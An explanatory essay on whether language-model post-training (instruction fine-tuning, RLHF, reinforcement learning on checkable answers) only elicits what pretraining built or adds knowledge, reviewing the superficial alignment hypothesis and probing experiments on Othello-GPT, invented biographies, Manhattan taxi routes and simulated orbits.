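# What language models represent and what they express: testing whether post-training supplies the difference

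## What pretraining and post-training are each said to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or fragment across a very large body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. During post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, answer questions and refuse some requests. Assistants such as ChatGPT have gone through both stages.

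A common view is that pretraining supplies a model's knowledge and post-training makes that knowledge usable without adding to it. This view depends on a distinction between what a model represents and what it expresses. A base model might represent internally who wrote a book, or where a character in a story is standing, and still generate text that conveys none of it. Post-training would then get the model to express what it already represents. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and most of the tests depend on details of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

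### From a question to an answer

In the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The user types the question after "Q:" and ends the line with "A:". Software cuts this text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new list for every token, called its hidden state, drawing on the tokens before it. In the upper layers, the hidden state at the final colon can reflect the entire question, so if the model has retrieved Darwin's name by then, these numbers must encode it.

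The last step turns numbers into words. The model multiplies the top-layer hidden state of the last token by a fixed table of weights and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into output probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(logit i) / [sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j]

Suppose an invented vocabulary has four tokens, with logits of 5 for "Charles", 3 for "Darwin", 2 for "The" and 0 for "Who". The exponentials are about 148, 20, 7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 84, 11, 4 and 0.6 percent. The software then either takes the most probable token or samples, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again. If the chosen token is "Charles", Jurafsky and Martin expect "Darwin" to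 be the most probable next token.

Developers often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the formula. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Charles" in the example rises from 84 to 98 percent, even though the model is unchanged.

A researcher who wants to know what a model expresses can look at the generated text or at the output probabilities, which hold more detail. If the model gives "Thomas" 40 percent and the correct "Charles" 35 percent, software that always takes the top token will begin the name with "Thomas" every time, though the probabilities show that "Charles" was close. Studies of the gap between representation and expression differ in which they measure, and the gap can look wider in the text than in the probabilities.

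### Why a base model may not answer

The "A:" at the end of the Darwin example matters because a base model has learned to continue text, and a question isn't always followed by an answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, another chapter of the same book, reprint two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. One prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The other was a request for a French translation of "The small dog", and the output was "The small dog crossed the road."

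Both of these are reasonable predictions. A one-line request like that could easily appear on a web page of similar requests, such as a worksheet or a list of essay topics, where the next line is probably another request. We can't tell from the output whether the model could have explained the moon landing.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a talk by Nathan Lambert (2026), who builds open post-trained models, includes a milder example. The prompt is the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, names Bush in a complete sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. The base model also expressed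 the fact, but it kept generating text afterward.

The base version of GPT-3 could also follow instructions after a very simple prompt, as a commenter called Jozdien showed on the forum LessWrong in reply to rpglover64's (2023) question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*. After a few lines, the model began to repeat itself and make up new questions.

In few-shot prompting, a user puts two or three questions with their answers before the real question. Jurafsky and Martin note that these examples can improve performance even when their answers are wrong. The main benefit seems to come from showing the task and the output format. This fits the idea that a base model often fails because the prompt doesn't indicate what sort of text comes next. The evidence is weaker than it may look, though, because a missing cue could explain some failures and a lack of knowledge could explain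 others.

### How developers train the model further

The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. People write or collect instructions and good responses to them, and developers then continue training the model on these pairs. Jurafsky and Martin stress that the objective is still next-token prediction. For each token of the example response, training raises the probability the model gives that token, given everything before it. That is, training minimises the sum of −log p(response token | instruction, earlier response tokens).

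That sum does not separate format from content. If an example response opens with a polite acknowledgement and then states a fact that never occurred in the pretraining data, the same update raises the probability of both. The method therefore can't establish that fine-tuning teaches format and leaves knowledge unchanged. That claim depends on what the examples contain and what the model learns from them.

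Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, suits goals that people find easier to judge than to demonstrate. The recipe that others copied comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

- Contractors wrote model responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result, a set of about 13,000 prompts.
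- Contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a separate reward model, which gives any response a single score.
- The fine-tuned model generated responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of the kinds of response that scored well.

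The reward model learns scores such that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B equals σ(score A − score B), where σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is about 73 percent. The reinforcement step then trains the language model to maximise the expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, so a larger β discourages such movement more strongly.

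The penalty in RLHF is designed to discourage large changes to the model. The algorithm also learns from responses that the model itself generates, so a response with practically no chance of appearing doesn't get reinforced. Both features suggest that RLHF selects among things the model could already do, but they don't prove it, because many small shifts can add up to behaviour that the starting model would almost never have produced.

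Some tasks don't need a human judge. A program can compare a model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or run tests on a piece of code, and assign the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or more plainly, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Lambert credits the developers of Tülu 3 with naming it and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making it popular in 2025.

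*Lecture 1* of Lambert's course says what each kind of training does. Pretraining builds world knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities. Fine-tuning on instructions teaches the question-and-answer format. RLHF reshapes whole responses, and training on checkable answers enhances the model's ability on questions of that kind. This is a useful summary of the usual view, but "enhances" could mean that the model gains an ability or that it uses an existing one more reliably.

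### Reading information out of hidden states

If a model can hold information that its output doesn't convey, researchers need another way to detect it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from the model's hidden states. To build a probe for truth, one could write several hundred statements, half of them true ("Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*") and half false ("Dickens wrote *The Origin of Species*"), run each through the model, and save the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. A simple probe multiplies each number in that hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model's, until true statements score higher than false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements that weren't used to train it.

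A probe on the top layer and the model's own output step can disagree because they apply different weights to the same hidden state. The output weights are trained to predict the next token. If people on the web repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, the misconception is the better prediction, whatever else the hidden state contains. Probes can also read lower layers, which may contain information that later layers do not pass on to the output.

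A probe is trained on the researcher's labels, so it may detect something that only correlates with truth in that dataset, such as how famous the names are. Even a probe that does detect truth shows only that the information is present in the model's hidden state. Testing whether the model uses that information to generate text requires a different experiment, such as changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes to match.

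Researchers often grade a probe, or any other score, by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", so researchers can use it to compare a probe with the model's output probabilities even though the two are on different scales. Hidden knowledge is correct information that a probe recovers from the model's hidden states better than any score the researchers tried on its output probabilities.

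### The argument and where it comes from

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), the post in which Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike announced InstructGPT, is an early and influential statement of the argument. They suggest thinking of the training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that users had trouble bringing out with prompts alone. The procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining, so they argue that it had little capacity to teach anything new.

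Post-training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the pretraining, 60 for the reinforcement learning and 4.9 for the fine-tuning. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.

This argument is only suggestive. The small budget makes it unlikely that RLHF taught GPT-3 anything on the scale of what it learned in pretraining. But 13,000 demonstrations could contain thousands of facts, and an update that takes little compute could in principle teach a skill. The premise is also out of date. Lambert reports that developers now put far more compute into every stage of post-training, and increasingly into reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

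Ouyang and colleagues' experiments support the idea better than the budget does. Their contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With less than a hundredth of the parameters, the smaller model very probably stored fewer facts, so the contractors must have had another reason to prefer it. The obvious candidate is that it followed instructions better. A good few-shot prompt also narrowed the difference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with such a prompt in 71 percent.

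These ratings measure how well a response serves the user, however, so a model can gain on them without any change in what it knows, or even while losing knowledge. Something like this loss happened with InstructGPT, which at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests. OpenAI calls this effect an alignment tax, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The view that post-training only unlocks what a model already has does not obviously explain the drop, unless the model kept the abilities being tested but did not show them.

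Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put the argument more boldly in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release. According to an edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described pretraining as learning a world model. The reasoning is that text is a projection of the world, so a network that compresses text well enough has to learn some representation of the process that produced it, including people, their motives and their situations. On this view, the representation becomes finer as the network's predictions become more accurate.

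Sutskever distinguished a base model, which in effect estimates how a random piece of internet text would continue from a given opening, from a truthful and helpful assistant. The moon-landing prompt shows the difference. He said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning supply what the base model lacks, but that in this second stage "we are not teaching it new knowledge"; the developers communicate to the network what they want it to be. He still called the stage extremely important, because the better the developers do it, the more useful and reliable the network becomes. *AI Opener* (2023), NVIDIA's write-up of the event, quotes the same two-stage description but not the remark about knowledge.

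This goes well beyond the 2022 post. Lowe and Leike had written about capabilities already in GPT-3 without specifying their form inside the network, while Sutskever claimed that the network represents the world behind the text. In the talk, he supported this with an OpenAI result from before the first GPT. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit in it that tracked whether the review was favourable. This is a real example of prediction producing a representation that nobody had asked for, but whether a review is favourable is a much simpler property than human motives. Sutskever offered no evidence in the talk for the statement that post-training teaches no new knowledge.

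OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch page for the model, came out the same week and is more guarded. It says that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process", while the steering of the model comes from post-training, and that without careful prompting the base model may not respond to a question by answering it. As evidence, it reports that RLHF did not improve GPT-4's exam results and made them worse unless the developers took active steps to prevent this. Exam results are a more relevant test of knowledge than preference ratings because exam questions have right answers.

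The TruthfulQA results on the same page are harder to interpret. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that pair the truth with popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. After RLHF, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, even though post-training had added nothing on exams. A defender of the argument can reply that the base model held the truth but reproduced the misconceptions because web text does. That may well be right, but the scores would look the same if RLHF had taught the model something about which sayings to distrust.

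### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this argument the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model well, and tested this by fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 examples.

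Zhou and colleagues don't write the hypothesis as a formula, but the word "subdistribution" suggests one. Web text mixes many formats: answers, lists of questions, forum quarrels, advertisements. The probability of a right answer after a bare question is then a sum over formats:

p(right answer | question) = sum over formats f of p(f | question) × p(right answer | question, f)

Suppose a base model responds to a question with a direct answer 20 percent of the time, is right in 90 percent of those cases, and never gives the correct answer in any other format. It then answers correctly 18 percent of the time. If post-training makes the model always answer directly, with the same 90 percent accuracy, its score rises to 90 percent even though it has learned nothing about the subject of the question. Adding "A:" to the prompt also changes how often the model answers directly. Read strictly, the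 hypothesis is that post-training changes how often the model uses each format but not its accuracy within each format.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a format. A model that writes out its working before giving a result is using a particular format, and it also gets more problems right. The hypothesis is consistent with large gains in ability if showing working counts as a format, but the same gains refute it otherwise. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" without precise definitions, and that critics have exploited this. Its supporters have also argued from different facts. Some point to how few examples a base model needs, others to how few of its parameters have to change, and others to how much a good prompt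 can do with no training. These needn't go together, since a task could take very few examples and still require changing a great many parameters.

The success of light tuning doesn't prove the hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that light tuning should work, but it could work for other reasons, for instance because a capable network learns quickly. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly concludes that the early studies show superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, but don't fully validate the hypothesis or measure how much of alignment is superficial.

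### Elicitation without "superficial"

Nathan Lambert's *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in 2025, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours already in the base model. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, sampling or light training. Lambert compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, spends the year working on aerodynamics and systems, and often gains more from this work than from the new chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, while the developers left most of the pretraining unchanged.

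Lambert thinks Zhou and colleagues had the right intuition for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model a lot and raise its scores on tests of chat quality, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. The effects of post-training are not superficial either. Developers can apply reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems to a base model and get a model that writes long chains of reasoning and scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of style.

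The main rival view, as Lambert presents it, is that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a project in which math performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million fine-tuning examples. Lambert replies that most of the improvement came early in that training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now achieves far more. If a model improves that much from so little data, the ability was probably latent.

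That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A model can attempt each of a few thousand problems many times and receive a reward for each attempt, so the number of prompts understates how much signal it received. Lambert also grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and suggests assuming by default that the model encountered it in pretraining. That assumption is sensible for planning a training run but risky for weighing evidence, because almost any gain can then be explained as elicitation. In March 2026 Lambert was still telling audiences that base models set the ceiling and that the job of post-training has been to reach it, while listing as an open question whether larger reinforcement learning runs elicit abilities or teach them.

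The argument also depends on where post-training begins. Interconnects counts everything after most of pretraining as post-training, including a late phase on high-quality web data. That phase is next-token prediction on new documents, and it would be strange if it added no knowledge. The argument is plausible only if post-training is limited to the later training that shapes how a model responds, meaning fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning.

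### Three claims that can fail separately

All these statements run several ideas together. Pulled apart, the argument consists of three claims:

1. Pretraining builds world representations. The hidden states of a base model carry information about the situation or the facts that a text describes, over and above the wording of the text.
2. The base model does not reliably express that information.
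3. Post-training closes the gap between the two, and does so without adding knowledge or ability.

Good predictions alone don't establish the claim about world representations. A model can complete "The square root of 4 is" because that string appeared many times in its training data, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. The claim would be weaker if probes on a base model's hidden states read the situation no better than probes on the bare words or on a network of the same design with random weights, because the probe would then be computing the situation itself. It would also be weaker if a probe that succeeds on one set of statements dropped to an AUC near 0.5 on a new topic or phrasing. A failure is harder to interpret when the information is readable but changing it doesn't change the output. The representation then exists, but it can't be what makes the model predict well,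 which is the role Sutskever gave it.

The claim about expression must specify how the model was prompted. It is nearly trivial if the model gets a bare question and generates text freely, as the moon-landing output shows. A more interesting test of the base model uses a clear format, a few examples, and perhaps several samples. If its text then conveyed as much as the best probe could read, post-training would have no gap to close, though users would still have the nuisance of prompting carefully. The output probabilities provide a stricter test. If they ranked right answers above wrong ones with the same AUC as the probe, the information would already have reached the output, and the failure would lie in turning probabilities into text. The model has hidden knowledge in the proper sense only if the probe outperforms the output probabilities. Llama's continuation about George W. Bush is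 slight evidence against the claim, since the right name came first.

Part of the claim about post-training is that it closes the gap between what a model represents and what it expresses. This part is wrong if a post-trained model still holds a good deal of correct information that its output doesn't convey, or if post-training makes the output less faithful to the hidden states, as it might if it rewards pleasing answers. OpenAI said that GPT-4 became less calibrated in post-training, meaning that its stated probabilities were a worse match for how often it was right. This may be an example of the second problem.

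The claim that post-training adds nothing is false if the post-trained model gives right answers that no one can get from the base model by prompting or sampling, and that no probe can find in the base model's hidden states. This is hard to show because researchers can try only so many prompts, so an ability they don't find may still be there. Sampling many answers can cause the opposite error, crediting the base model with knowledge it lacks. On a question with four options, 16 blind guesses will include the right one 99 percent of the time. In a cleaner test, experimenters who control the training data would put a fact into the fine-tuning examples that was nowhere in pretraining, and see whether the model can use it afterwards. Success would show that post-training can add knowledge, but researchers would still have to measure how much of the benefit of ordinary post-training comes about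 that way.

GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA illustrate what the third claim requires. If RLHF added nothing in this case, the base model's hidden states must already have separated the true answers from the popular falsehoods, even though its answers did so only a little better than GPT-3.5's. OpenAI published scores for the answers, which are consistent with either account.

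## Experiments with models trained on small, fully known worlds

OpenAI's TruthfulQA scores couldn't show whether post-training taught GPT-4 anything, partly because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 had already learned. Researchers who write the training data themselves, drawing every sequence from a board game, a street map or a list of invented people, know exactly what there is to represent. They can check a probe against the truth at every step and decide which facts appear at which stage of training. But these experiments are less realistic, because the models are small, mostly between 25 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and learn from a single kind of sequence.

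### Reading a board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Predicting a legal move requires knowing the current colour of many discs, and a disc can change colour several times in a game.

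The model, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of squares, one token per move, from 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers did not give it the rules, a picture of the board, or information about which squares are next to each other. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, against 93 percent for a network of the same design with random weights. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the researchers trained another copy after deleting every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

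To find out whether the model tracks the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's hidden state after the latest move. A linear probe misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than its error of about 27 percent on the random network. A slightly more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7 percent.

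Training had put something in the hidden states that made the board much easier to read. A flexible probe might be computing the board from traces of the moves, but the random network's hidden states also contain those traces, and the same probe still got about 26 percent of squares wrong on that network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probe had failed. Using the same model, they changed the probe's labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with 75 percent for the colour labels. The rules are the same for both players, so the model can reuse one computation on every turn if it tracks which player owns each disc relative to whose turn it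 is, rather than the disc's colour. The same pattern in the hidden state then means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, so a linear probe can't use it to identify colour.

Later papers support this result. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) retested a linear probe on 1,000 new games and found 99.4 percent accuracy at layer 5 and almost the same accuracy in the layers above. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear board representations appear even in models with one layer and one attention head, and get stronger with depth. Negative results can mislead, since anyone who had stopped at the linear colour probe would have concluded that the model barely tracked the board.

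### Editing the board

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, because the later layers may ignore it. To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the board in the hidden state, left the list of moves alone, and checked whether the predictions changed. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on a partial game and choose a square, for example one where the probe reads a white disc.
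2. Adjust the hidden state of the latest move in small steps until the probe reads a black disc there. Each step is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the hidden state, L is the probe's error relative to the desired board, and α is the step size.
3. Repeat this at each later layer, because otherwise the model brings back information about the original board.
4. Compare the model's top N predictions with the N moves that are legal on the edited board, and count the wrong inclusions and omissions.

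The edited model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case when scored against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. This difference indicates that the later layers use the board representation.

The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. I think this is the most impressive result in the study, because the model can't have memorised what comes next on these boards. It must be computing legal moves from the squares it represents.

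Nanda and colleagues produced the same effect by adding a fixed direction to the hidden state at each layer. Shifting a square's representation toward "mine" or "yours" gave 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Shifting it toward "empty", as if nobody had played there, gave 0.02 against 2.73. This simpler edit is a cleaner test of what the direction means, because Li and colleagues' method can more easily produce an odd change that happens to alter the predictions.

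Even when an edit to the board representation is effective, the model may also be using other information. From around the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model probably has shortcuts for crowded boards, where most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But edits late in the game still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the board representation mattered there too.

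Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a model trained on next-token prediction can form a representation of its world and rely on it. It is much less informative about the gap between what a model represents and what it expresses. The model's 60 tokens are all moves, so it can't output the colour of a disc, and the moves it does output are almost always legal.

### Biographies that a model can recite

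The form of the output matters more for facts. A model may be trained on text saying that someone was born in Princeton and later be given a question worded quite differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in part 3.1 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city in six sentences, each drawn from about 50 templates. The attributes are random except the work city, which depends on the employer.

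They pretrained GPT-2-style models on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the other half. This setup is close to a small-scale version of what the superficial alignment hypothesis describes, because pretraining supplies every fact and fine-tuning shows the model what a question and an answer look like.

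When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the biographies but correctly answered only 9.7 percent of questions about people in the test half. It had learned to predict the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy. Most of its correct answers were about birth dates, which always came first after the name and which it got right 33 percent of the time. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, also failed, as did every fine-tuning setting tested, including updates to all the weights. With all its weights updated, the model answered questions about people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, so it could evidently produce the answer format.

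Changing the pretraining text helped, and the table compares several versions. The probe column shows how accurately a probe can read the first token of the employer's name from the hidden state before the biography has revealed any of the six facts.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning, all six facts | Employer read by a probe before any fact appears |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, fixed order | 9.7% | under 3% |
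| One copy, shuffled sentences | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five rewordings, fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Same wording, five shuffles | 70% | 97% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

In the fixed-order case, the probe could recover the employer only at the words just before it, such as "She had a professional role at", where its accuracy jumped to over 99 percent. The model had stored the employer as something that follows from the rest of the biography.

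This would satisfy the training objective. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. By the time the model has to predict an employer, the date and city nearly always identify the person, and the university and major narrow it down further. The model therefore doesn't have to connect the employer to the name. When the sentences are in random order, the employer sometimes comes first, and then the name is the only clue, as it is in a question.

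Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with another probe, which read the facts from the model's hidden state when the input was only the person's name. Across the different versions of the data, the probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. The probe is close to linear, so its failure alone doesn't prove that the information was missing from the hidden state. But fine-tuning could have learned a more complicated way to extract the facts, and it failed too.

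A model can hold a fact in its weights or in its hidden state. The fixed-order model has the employer in its weights, since it can complete the biography, but its hidden state after reading the name doesn't seem to contain the employer in any usable form. Someone could still extract the fact by prompting the model with the first four sentences of the biography, but they would already need to know the person's birth date, birth city, university and major.

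These results bear on the claim that post-training closes the gap between what a model represents and what it expresses without adding knowledge. Post-training doesn't always close the gap. The fixed-order model had memorised every fact, yet ordinary fine-tuning on questions barely helped. There is fairly good support, though, for the claim that post-training adds no knowledge. When the model was pretrained on five shuffled rewordings, fine-tuning on questions about half of the people produced 96.6 percent accuracy on the other half. This is a very clear example of elicitation, because the fine-tuning questions contained no facts about the people in the test, and probes had already found those facts in the pretrained model.

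The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with a single fixed-order biography per person. The model first learned the answers for the people in the questions, then connected them with those people's biographies, and only later generalised to everyone else. So question-and-answer examples can affect how a model stores facts if they appear early enough in training. This fits poorly with a strict view that pretraining builds knowledge and question formats can be left until later.

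A large model would probably get into the fixed-order situation less often than the 9.7 percent suggests. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Seeing some people described in many ways taught the model to attach facts to names in general. Text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect, so the varied examples had to resemble the obscure ones. Web text has plenty of celebrities and questions with answers, so the facts most at risk are those that appear in one fixed wording, in a kind of document with few similar examples that are better covered.

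*Facts in Stats* (2025) treats a question as one more template for stating a fact. It summarises the biography result as showing that a model fine-tuned on questions can recall a fact only if the fact appeared in several templates during pretraining. The celebrity experiment shows that this is a little too strict, because variety in other people's biographies can largely substitute for variety in how the fact itself is stated.

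### Taxi routes and an impossible Manhattan

The biography model had the facts but couldn't use them to answer questions. A model can also give excellent answers despite having an incoherent picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for this in models trained on taxi directions.

The experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took pickup and dropoff points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination, and the compass direction of each turn. One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks through the streets.

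All three models did very well on the usual tests. Their predicted next turn was almost always legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection correctly 91 to 99 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 percent of new start and destination pairs.

A model can pass a next-step test while tracking very little. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect 4 played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move from more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

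They therefore scored longer continuations in two ways. The compression score tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. It should, because the same continuations are legal after both. The distinction scores test whether, after two routes that lead to different situations, the model finds the continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other. A model "allows" a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1 percent.

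| Training routes | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores in the first two rows are partly unfair. A model trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, but the score counts this as a failure to know the street. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because two cars at the same corner with the same destination have the same shortest route ahead of them, however they got there. The random-walk model doesn't favor short routes, yet it still treated the same place differently in half of the cases. The compression score is strict, though, because it counts an error if the model allows even one continuation after one route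 but not after the other.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and many flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional errors could produce these features, they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map from these altered routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

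The practical consequences appeared when the researchers replaced some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones, as if roads were closed. With 1 percent of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 percent, and with 10 percent replaced it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model did far better, still completing 74 percent of trips when three quarters of its turns were replaced. Its training data had included turns from places that efficient routes would never pass through.

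The high probe scores now look less reassuring. A probe can recover the current intersection from the random-walk model's hidden state 99 percent of the time, but the model's predictions still depend on how the car got there. The model may use the location together with leftover details of the route, or it may use something else that usually gives the same answer. The probe can't distinguish these possibilities. The obvious next experiment would be to edit the location in the hidden state and see which turns the model then predicts are possible.

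Othello-GPT scored well on the same measures when it was trained on random games. A version that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games scored badly, and it broke down when Vafa and colleagues forced it into unexpected moves. The taxi and Othello results both suggest that a coherent model of the world is more likely to come from varied data than from expert games or efficient routes, which cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

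The network's depth also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi task with 48 layers instead of 12, with about the same number of parameters, and reports substantial gains from extra depth and almost none from extra width. It also changed the test routes so that they didn't require longer planning than the training data, because a planning failure can be mistaken for a bad map. Some of the original incoherence may therefore reflect shallow networks and hard test routes. Newer work still makes the basic criticism. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi task because it reveals broken routes that next-step accuracy hides, and *Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests whether models can recover the board position from the moves of 10 million chess games.

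### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a model does with its representation when it has to learn something new. This question bears more directly on the argument about post-training, since fine-tuning is supposed to draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). The historical comparison is with Kepler, who could predict orbits from their shapes, and Newton, who explained them with a force:

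F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

If the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, a little fine-tuning should teach it to output forces. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1 percent of the true force vectors along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its outputs. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

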